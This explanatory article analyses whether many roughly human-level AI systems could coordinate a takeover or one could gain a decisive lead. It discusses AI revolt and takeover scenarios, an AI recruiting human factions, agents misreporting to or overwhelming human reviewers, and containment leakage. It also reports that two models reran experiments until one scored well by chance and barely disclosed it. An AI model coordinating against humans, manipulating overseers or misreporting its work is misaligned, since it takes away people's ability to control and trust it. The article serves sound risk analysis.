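# One dominant AI or many: could roughly human-level AI systems coordinate a takeover?

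## What a singleton is and how the argument from many AI systems runs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems take power from humans and keep it. Until recently, most writing on the subject pictured one laboratory's AI improving itself, outrunning its rivals and ending up in control of the world. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) calls that view "AI monotheism" and contrasts it with a future in which large numbers of AI systems of roughly equal power trade and compete with one another. Some people find the second picture reassuring because AI systems that wanted to overthrow humans would first have to organise themselves, and large groups of humans are bad at that. Whether AI systems could organise matters most if they are *roughly human-level*, meaning that they do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, though better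 at some tasks and worse at others. Such a system would presumably need help to take over, while a vastly superior one might not.

### One decision-maker or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first kind of world a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

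A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent computer would each qualify as a singleton. A singleton can contain an enormous variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only keep the peace in the background, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day. An ordinary world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth, because it would no longer be the highest authority in the region.

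Bostrom also allowed for singletons that arise without conquest. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check on one another, the holdouts do better by joining. If the code is detailed enough to steer the whole society towards common goals, the society becomes a singleton. On this broad definition, a world can begin with many independent AI systems and still end with one decision-making agency, because a successful alliance among them would count.

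Bostrom left open whether a singleton would be a good thing. A good one could stop arms races that rival powers cannot stop by themselves, but a bad one would ruin the whole civilisation, since there would be no healthier neighbour to invade it, take in refugees or set an example. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

A *multipolar outcome* is a world in which several independent agents or groups hold power and none can overrule the rest, as with states today. Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarised his definition as a situation where no single agent takes over the world. Grace also relayed his warning that such a world is harder to predict, because one has to know how the agents will interact as well as what each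 wants. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* distinguishes a multipolar world with only a few AI systems, an oligopoly that game theory can describe player by player, from a "fully diluted" one with so many that only the tools of economics and evolutionary biology apply.

A world of many powers could come under a singleton if one of them gained a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition. The term is also from Bostrom's 2014 book, and writers on international security have since adopted it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how one country's lead in AI would look to foreign governments, applies it to states and adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the size of the necessary lead depends on the opposition.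 A technology that could have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Having such an advantage is different from using it. In a 2008 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a technology might give someone the option of becoming a singleton, but that we couldn't infer from this whether they would take it.

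It can also be hard to say afterwards whether anyone had the option. In the comments under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, an earlier session of the same reading group, one participant proposed the United States of 1945 as an example, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and had only a few. Another doubted that losing a few cities would have defeated the Soviet Union, since it had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace commented that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it much harder to do the same.

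### Four ways to count AI systems

People who predict "many AIs" may be counting different things. Suppose three companies each offer one AI model, and a million copies are working at once for two hundred thousand customers. A *model* is one trained AI system, defined by its parameters, the numbers set by training. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text and data it is working from). An instance that acts on its own is also an *agent*.

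If we count each instance separately, there are a million AIs. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) argued that this count matters even if a developer trains only one advanced system, because there will be strong incentives to copy it many times to get more work out of it. We should then ask what the whole group can do. Ngo observed that humans threatened chimpanzees because millions of humans learned from one another, not because any individual human was clever enough to take over the world.

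There are three AI systems if we count models rather than copies. If all the copies of a model tended to make the same choices, a plot would need the agreement of three parties, not a million. How similarly copies act is an empirical question, but they have more in common than a million people do, since any flaw that training left in a model's parameters is present in all of its several hundred thousand copies.

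Counting by developer also gives three, but only because each company in the example has its own model. If two of them licensed the third's model instead, there would still be three developers but only one model. Developers matter because they can read the logs, change the training and switch the machines off. A company also has a commercial motive to notice when a competitor's product misbehaves.

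The last way to count the AI systems is by the people giving them orders, of whom there are two hundred thousand here. Their orders conflict. One instance drafts a bid for a building contractor while another, perhaps a copy of the same model, drafts a competing bid. Paulson (2023), in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, expected loyalties to divide in this way, with most AI systems working for the humans who made them or the humans they work with most closely. Such loyalties give some protection against an AI revolt, but less against a person in charge of one of the companies who can instruct every instance of its model at once, although that would be a human takeover using obedient AI systems.

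The number of AI systems that would have to coordinate depends on whether we count models or running instances of them. The same situation could involve three models and a million instances, so a sceptic might picture a million conspirators trying to keep a secret while someone more worried pictures three players reaching a deal.

### The argument and its premises

The argument developed over roughly twenty years. Bostrom published informal remarks on the singleton in 2002, wrote them up as the 2005 paper, and supplied the vocabulary of decisive advantage and multipolar scenarios in 2014. The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky in late 2008 was mainly about whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind, but they also disagreed about what to hope for. Yudkowsky dreaded a future without a singleton, in which countless agents would waste their resources on defence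 and on racing to grab more, while Hanson was wary of the total war that creating one might require. Between 2019 and 2023 the dispute moved to online forums and turned mainly to whether many systems could unite. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argued that AI systems no more capable than humans could come to outnumber them and command more resources, which would give the systems the advantage if they coordinated. A forum reply, *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, objected that this assumed the point in doubt, that such a population could coordinate at all. By February 2023 Paulson was asking directly why anyone expected AI systems to coordinate better than people do.

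Set out in full, the sceptical case has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will arrive as many systems, none of them dominant.
2. No one of these systems could overpower humanity alone.
3. A takeover would therefore need many of them to act together.
4. Joint revolt against an established order is hard, as human experience shows.
5. AI systems will face the same obstacles.

The conclusion is that a *coordinated uprising*, joint action by many AI instances to take power from humans, is unlikely.

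People who argue this way can grant that some AI systems will be *misaligned*, meaning they will pursue goals that conflict with what their developers or users intend. Their claim is about what misaligned systems could accomplish together. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares such systems to criminals and sociopaths, who make up a nontrivial share of any human population but do not run it. The essay also explains that the number of systems matters because if the first advanced AI becomes a singleton, its makers have only one chance to get its goals right, whereas if it is one among many, people can study its failures and build the next one better.

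Hanson (2023), in *AI risk again*, puts the first two premises in economic terms. He writes that innovations and the ventures behind them have always been small compared with the world economy, and that AI ventures will probably be small too. He expects that an AI will occasionally escape its owners' control, in the equivalent of a coup, but that humans as a whole will do fine if each venture is only a small part of the world.

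That reasoning treats two different comparisons as one, and premise 1 could be true even if premise 2 is false. Premise 1 compares an AI system with its rivals. Premise 2 compares it with everyone who would resist it, including humans and other AI systems, and whether it could overcome them depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, when defence is at least as easy as attack, the rest of the population can contain a rogue system and shut it down, provided a large enough share of that population is aligned. When attack is far easier, a single misaligned system could do immense damage, or even take over, although many other systems are equally capable.

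Premise 3 leaves out human allies. The reading group under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* discussed Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. One participant objected that their forces were far larger, because local rebels had joined in droves, wrongly expecting to be well placed afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such helpers too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions rather than robots against humans, with the AI advising one faction and somehow ending up in charge. This is speculation, but a system too weak to win alone can recruit people who do not understand what they are helping with, and then it does not need a second AI.

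Premise 4 rests on historical cases, and which cases are relevant depends on whether we count instances or models. A million instances deciding whether to rebel resemble a population under a dictator, while three models are more like three generals, who have far fewer people to consult before acting.

The argument depends most on premise 5. Paulson defended it by reviewing the reasons people had given for expecting AI systems to coordinate unusually well, which Paulson found weak. AI systems might learn whom to trust by reading one another's code, but Paulson compared this to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Similar training might give AI systems similar aims, but humans are even more alike and still fall out. These objections address particular mechanisms, so they leave open whether other mechanisms would work, or whether better tools for reading neural networks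 would make these ones work.

Premise 5 could also be true and the conclusion still false. A commenter in a 2022 forum thread, *Linkpost: Robin Hanson, why not wait on AI risk*, thought that AI systems with merely human skill at coordination would more likely than not join a coup once it had a high probability of success. Premise 4 is only that joint revolt is hard, so it can still happen. If AI systems came to outnumber humans and to run much of what humans depend on, as Karnofsky imagined, they would face the same obstacles but have much more to gain from a successful revolt.

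Even if the argument were sound, it would rule out only one way for humans to lose power, which is AI systems coordinating to take it. Paulson agreed that humans could lose power even if AI systems were poor at coordinating, and someone noted in reply that the conquistadors fought each other while conquering everyone else.

Coordination also matters in the scenario that the argument sets aside, because a single dominant AI would very likely consist of a great many instances that have to work together. Hanson made this one of the conditions for a takeover by a single system, which would have to be extremely good at managing its own, suddenly enormous, internal coordination problems. Anyone who doubts that AI systems could organise a revolt therefore has some reason to doubt that one system could run the world. Conversely, whatever would let a million copies of one model function as a single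 agent would also make it easier for them to rebel together.

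## Whether one AI system could gain a decisive lead

A developer with a modest lead might turn it into a decisive strategic advantage, contrary to the sceptical argument's assumption that no AI system will dominate the rest. In the usual account, the developer trains a model good enough to do some of its AI research, so the next model arrives sooner and can do more of that work. Competitors with slightly worse models get slightly less help and fall further behind with each round. Eventually the leader has weapons, or skills in hacking or persuasion, that nobody else can resist.

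This loop could be powerful because the supply of AI labour grows much faster than the supply of scientists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the growth of human research effort at under 5% a year. It estimates that the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow about 25-fold a year. Each year, developers have about 2.5 times more computing power for running models, and a model of the same ability needs about a tenth as much of it. The growth in AI labour hardly matters while AI does little of the research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

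### Bostrom on the speed of takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the research effort going into it, which he called "optimisation power", divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve further. At first, people supply the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system improves. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

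In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether the leading project would get far enough ahead to dominate. He thought this depended on how long the takeoff lasted compared with the gap between projects. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In past technology races between states, the runner-up usually arrived a few months to a few years after the winner. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. If takeoff lasted days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together. If it lasted months or years, he thought either outcome was possible.

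He didn't expect better surveillance to close the gaps completely, since a rival that can see what the leader is doing may still need many months to switch to the better approach. He also thought an AI would guard its lead better than a company would. Companies leak secrets because their employees have their own interests and competitors can poach or bribe them. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, so none would have a reason to sell its secrets. This reasoning depends on a very large number of running copies staying loyal to the whole, which is close to what the sceptics doubt.

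### Hanson on small, shared steps

Hanson doubted that the self-improvement loop would stay inside one project. In the 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool, which claims its tools are so good at improving one another that the company will soon dominate the world economy. He compared it to Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California, which invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s, the laboratory set out to build computer tools that would make its own staff better at building tools. The tools were remarkable, but the laboratory didn't get far ahead of the rest of the industry, because other people took up its ideas and developed them elsewhere.

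Hanson argued more broadly that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, each useful for a limited range of tasks. To be good at everything, a project needs thousands of these improvements. Other people will make most of them, and the project does better to buy or copy those than to reinvent them. The leader's advantage at any time is then only the few improvements that nobody else has yet, and those also leak to competitors.

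Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had never improved the brains of the people using them. The staff worked faster, but their own thinking still limited what they could do. An AI that improves its own software could improve its own thinking, so it would not have this limit. If he was right, AI's effect on the pace of research depends heavily on which tasks it takes over. Speeding up the typing and bookkeeping would give a developer something like Engelbart's laboratory, and improvement would become self-reinforcing only when AI could also supply the ideas and judgement.

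### What a lag is worth

The size of a lead depends on how fast the field is moving and how far behind the follower is in time. A common measure of progress is *effective computing power*, which counts better software as if it were more hardware, so a method that halves the computation needed for a result counts as doubling the hardware. If effective computing power grows *g*-fold a year and the follower reaches each level *L* years after the leader, the leader has *g*^*L* times as much as the follower.

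With sixfold growth a year and a lag of six months, the ratio between the leader and the follower is 6^0.5, or about 2.4. If AI research made progress ten times faster and the lag stayed the same, six months would contain five years of progress at the old pace, and the ratio would be 6^5, or about 7,800.

| Follower's lag | Sixfold growth a year | Twice that pace | Ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
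| 3 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 88 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 6 | 7,800 |
| 12 months | 6 | 36 | 60 million |

The size of a lead depends heavily on the growth rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year and the efficiency of training algorithms about threefold, for a combined growth of more than tenfold. At tenfold growth, a six-month lag puts a follower behind by a factor of about 3 at today's pace, and by 100,000 if progress is ten times faster. However, a rich follower can buy chips, so it may lag in algorithms without having less computing power. If we count only algorithms, the same lag is a factor of 1.7 at today's pace and about 240 at ten times that pace.

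The ratio between the leader and the follower grows only while progress is accelerating or the follower's lag is getting longer. A feedback loop isn't enough by itself, because if AI research merely keeps progress at a steady sixfold a year and the lag doesn't change, the leader stays 2.4 times ahead.

Lags can also shrink. A spy who steals the file containing a model's parameters can eliminate most of a lag in a day, and competitors can learn much from published papers, former employees and the leader's product. But very fast progress would make such copying less useful. At ten times the pace in the table, a thief who needed a month to steal a model and get it running would already be behind by a factor of more than four.

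The leader may also run out of improvements to make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects roughly another thousandfold gain in training algorithms over a decade. If no further gains were possible, a leader improving ten times as fast as the present rate of threefold a year would reach that limit in under eight months, and a follower six months behind would catch up six months later. To make its lead decisive, the leader would have to do something irreversible before then.

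It is uncertain what the stronger AI could do, because a lead in computing power does not translate directly into an equal lead in military or political power. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, GPT-4 took at least 100,000 times as much effective computing power to train as GPT-2, which mostly wrote grammatical nonsense. A factor of 7,800 could therefore mean a very large difference in ability. But a country with the weaker AI might still have nuclear weapons, and the stronger AI would need time to build anything that could neutralise them. The paper predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Weapons need factories and tests, which take time and which other governments may notice.

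Hacking needs neither, so a lead in software might matter most there. But a competitor that is behind can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a controlled test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it is 6–7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

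### Whether a slow takeoff would be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 forum post that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI took years to transform the economy. A lead of a given length gives a bigger advantage when technology moves faster, as in the table. Kokotajlo also thought the leader could lengthen its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everybody else's. To stop this, the others would have to keep secrets across a large part of the world economy, where somebody would always leak or sell them. A single company could keep its secrets more easily because it has far fewer people to watch.

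The main critic in the comments replied that companies usually get access to one another's private discoveries by paying for them. A project that sells nothing has less money for chips, energy and other people's inventions, so it should fall behind the projects that trade. Kokotajlo agreed that this would happen in the long run, but noted that investors and wealthy parent companies had already kept AI projects going for years without much revenue. Militaries routinely hoard technology. It is less clear whether backers could afford this once AI was making the whole economy grow very fast, because anyone who stayed out of that growth would soon be relatively poor.

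They also disagreed about where progress comes from. The critic thought it came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and much less from a few brilliant people talking to each other. In that case, a project would need a large share of the world's computers to leave everyone else behind, and by then it would be more like a coalition of states than a company. Kokotajlo answered that a project needed only more computing power than each of its rivals, not more than all of them combined. He doubted the rivals would join forces, since the second to tenth most powerful countries could together defeat the most powerful one but seldom try.

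The two disagreed less about states. The critic agreed that a major power could gain a large enough technological lead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

Since then, the leading developers have sold access to their models while keeping most of their development methods secret, as Kokotajlo had expected companies to do wherever they could. This weakens the critic's argument, since a developer can earn the money it needs without giving up its discoveries. But selling access also limits the secrecy, because competitors can study and imitate the model.

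### The gaps in late 2026

At the end of 2026, no developer appears to be far ahead of its closest rivals. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch's average gap between closed and open-weight models as eight points, or about four months. By that rough conversion, Google was about six weeks behind. With sixfold growth a year, a six-week lead amounts to a factor of about 1.2.

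Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November. But the top two models on the index still came from different companies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the other. The order can also differ by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra had set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. A lead in software engineering is probably worth more than one in mathematics to a developer that wants its AI to speed up its own research.

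Open-weight models suggest how quickly the best capabilities become available to everyone. For each such model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier releases, going back to Llama 3.1 in 2024, lagged by 71 to 130 days, so the gap has neither closed nor obviously widened.

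Mozilla arrived at a similar figure from the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Open models lagged closed models by about 4.4 months. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so by the lag formula they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Open models were improving faster, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months.

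All these comparisons use the dates when models were released to the public. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses its best model internally for months before selling it, its lead is longer than the one measured from public scores, and the model can help with research during those months.

The gap between countries is larger when we count hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese developer can't copy American chips as it can copy an American method. This supports Kokotajlo's critic, who thought a decisive lead was more plausible for a major power than for a single company.

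### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

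If effective computing power also grew at twice the old pace, a six-month lag would mean a sixfold gap instead of a 2.4-fold one. This is only an analogy, because METR measured benchmark scores, not computing power. For the lag itself to lengthen, Anthropic would also have to be speeding up more than its competitors, and the evidence for that is weak. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 for Anthropic alone and 1.4 with all developers included. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offered two other explanations. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. In October, Google was closer to the top than it had been since February.

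Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions are a small example of the hoarding Kokotajlo described, and they suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows things that would help its competitors.

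The result surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another METR finding, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

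This evidence doesn't show that the models can do the research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each, without internet access, and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. The benchmark for success was a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

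On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% once Owen and Bye accounted for how much its technique slowed training. It seemed to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Newer models could not match the human method either, though they had probably seen it in their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method, apparently from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results.

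The test covered only one invention, but its result fits METR's view. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". AI can double the pace of research while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Mantell and Stewart reported that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, the models did best at coding and data analysis and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. The loop still depends on human researchers, as it did in Engelbart's laboratory, but the tools are improving much faster than his did.

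### Later routes to a singleton

Even if several powers have advanced AI at first, a single power could still come to dominate later. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how a singleton could form after such a start, and one possibility was a second technological jump. His example was a world that first gets machine intelligence by copying human brains into software, and only later learns to design better minds from scratch. The first change might be gradual enough for many groups to keep up. The second might be much more abrupt, and whoever got there first could gain the decisive advantage that nobody gained from the first. The close scores of late 2026 come from developers using similar methods, so they are limited evidence of how far ahead a developer would be if it found a much better method.

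The other possibility was a treaty in which powers that could not defeat one another set up a common authority to end their arms races and wars. All of them could gain from this, and an authority strong enough to do it would be a singleton. Human governments have trouble agreeing on how to divide the gains and catch cheats. Bostrom thought that advanced AI might make monitoring easier, and that the parties might build an AI to enforce the terms if each could check that it didn't secretly favor another party. AI systems could make such a treaty among themselves, or go further and merge into one. None of the parties would need a lead over the others, and humans who had no bargaining power when the parties set the terms might get nothing from the treaty.

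## Why deployment may produce many systems of limited power

A close race between developers could still leave just a few enormous systems, each with access to everything its customers own, so it is not enough to make the reassuring form of premise 1 true. Sceptics usually expect a great many systems, each with a narrow job and little access to anything outside it, mostly because of what customers want to buy and can afford.

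### Drexler's services

When Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, companies were selling AI services such as translation, image recognition and web search. He expected them to keep adding services until the collection could do any task at a superhuman level, and he called the result "comprehensive AI services". He argued that writers on superintelligence had been wrong to imagine a single agent that pursued long-term goals, improved itself and could do everything.

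A service of this kind has a bounded task. A translation system, for example, is done once it has taken in one text and returned another. It may need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology to do this well. However, if its developers train it only to translate well with little computing power, it should use that power only for translating. Drexler thinks even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead a system to make plans for it.

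A fixed set of services could never be general, because clients keep wanting new things. Drexler argued that developing new services is itself a service that AI systems could provide. Some systems would interpret the client's request, while others would propose designs, test them and monitor the product in use. Together they could do whatever a general agent could do, including AI research, although no single system would have all the abilities. He suggested that software could match tasks to systems by representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, with similar ones close together, and sending each task to the nearest service. Online shops already matched searches to products this way.

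Drexler saw little reason to merge the services into one system. A company's chemists and its financial managers gain little from learning each other's work, and whoever coordinates them needs only a small part of what they know. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report compares the services to physical machines. The human body has to run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than a body can.

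Drexler still thought that somebody would probably build a general, self-improving agent unless others prevented it, because many people want to and widespread advanced services would make it easier. He hoped that by then humans would have superhuman help in containing it. He also warned that criminals could use the services, and that interactions among the services might produce agent-like behaviour that nobody had designed.

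The Slate Star Codex review doubted that narrow training would be enough for tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle such tasks with common sense drawn from many fields. The review also predicted pressure to build agents because they would be more effective.

Demand for agents has indeed been strong. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) analyses traffic on a platform through which developers use models from dozens of laboratories. In November 2026, software that behaved like an agent accounted for 79% of the text passing through the platform, up from 19% in December 2025. In October, such software averaged 112 turns per conversation and used a tool in 80% of its requests. These figures are consistent with Drexler's view, since he counted agents with set tasks among his services. An agent that takes a hundred steps to fix a bug still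 has a bounded task, but it chooses those steps itself and can change other systems along the way, so its task is much less tightly bounded than translation.

### Why cheaper agents get most of the work

Six years later, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, made a more explicitly economic case. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have this ability only as a group.

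Part of their case is that the best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. A firm that used such a model for four-fifths of its work and an expensive one for the rest would cut its bill by 72%. It would need a *router*, software that decides which model gets each request. Databricks, a data company, introduced one for coding tasks in August 2026.

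Spending on OpenRouter fits this pattern. In late November, open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), but closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. Customers therefore paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models, presumably for work where they thought the quality justified the price.

Deployment may also produce many specialized systems because no single developer knows what every hospital, law firm and factory needs. People closer to the work can give a model the right data, tools and sequence of steps. Tomašev and colleagues point out that such tailoring often makes an agent better in one field and worse elsewhere. Two firms can therefore start with the same model and end up with agents that are good at different things, and each can pay for the other's agent when it needs one.

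But Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to stay sparse if connecting them is expensive, and to grow quickly if common standards make it cheap. Even a well-connected team can do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 260 configurations, with the same tools and computing budget. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where the work divides easily. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the previous ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Team members have to condense what they know into messages, while a single agent has the whole history in its memory.

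They also found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more kinds of work, which weakens the argument for teams. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, cites an earlier analysis of more than 200 tasks, which found that using teams often improved results very little. The argument from price still holds, because a firm can save money by giving a whole task to one cheap agent.

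### A financial report, step by step

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a financial report. Agent A splits up the assignment. Agent B searches for news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Agent A then combines the results.

Suppose an investment firm adds a router to pick a model for each agent and a human manager to decide whether to invest. The paper proposes that every agent register a role and that the role determine which data and tools it can use. With such controls, the firm might divide roles and access as follows.

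| Participant | Information | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Each request, and the price of each model | Chooses which model does the work |
| Agent A | The assignment and the other agents' results | Assigns tasks and writes the report |
| Agent B | Public news and filings | Searches the web |
| Agent C | The filings that B found | Extracts figures |
| Agent D | The figures and the market news | Runs code on an isolated machine |
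| Manager | The report, and the logs on request | Spends money and stops the agents |

No agent in this arrangement can spend the firm's money. Agent D could write malicious code but can't send it anywhere. Agent B can reach the web but doesn't know why the firm wants the filings. If B wanted to misuse D's code, it would need D's help and probably A's as well, because B and D never communicate directly. This is the sort of obstacle sceptics have in mind.

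Agent A has more power than its permissions suggest, because the manager mostly sees what A writes. A could cause a bad investment by misreporting the figures, with no help from the other agents. The manager could catch this by checking the logs, but someone who approves two hundred reports a day will not check the logs for many of them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might manipulate human reviewers or overwhelm them with too much to review.

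The restrictions also make the agents less useful to the firm. If D could search the web for missing data, the report would be finished sooner. The paper calls this a "leakage problem": agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets them do so is also a possible way out.

### Competition between companies and states

Competition makes many systems more likely. Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading models and no model that dominated across all uses. OpenRouter added about 1.8 models a day in 2026, and the number of companies running models for its customers rose from 78 to 131.

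Governments and public bodies also have reasons to want their own models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data and training code. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Neither project depended on a large American or Chinese company taking an interest. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Even with a ban, developers could not have recalled the models people had already downloaded.

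However, competition does much less to limit each system's power. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careful suppliers may lose customers to careless ones. Competition also pushes firms to give their agents more permissions. If one investment firm lets its agents trade without waiting for a manager's approval, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. This could produce many systems that each have a lot of power.

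### General models and large suppliers

The weakest part of Drexler's forecast is the idea that different tasks would need different systems. In 2019, one network recognised faces, another translated text and another played Go. General language models now do many separate jobs, including translation and much of programming.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) defends the older view, arguing that a system that concentrates on one task should improve more than one that divides its capacity among unrelated tasks. This is plausible for a fixed amount of capacity, but general models are often bigger. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large scientific model with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.14 on a test about fluorescent proteins, and the specialist scored 2.57. The general model's developers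 had also rewritten the data in more fluent language, so generality doesn't account for the whole difference.

Specialist models also did badly in other tests. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about real experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a model with extra medical training understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident. But specialists can still be useful as assistants. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that general and specialist medical models together did better on three clinical tasks than either kind alone.

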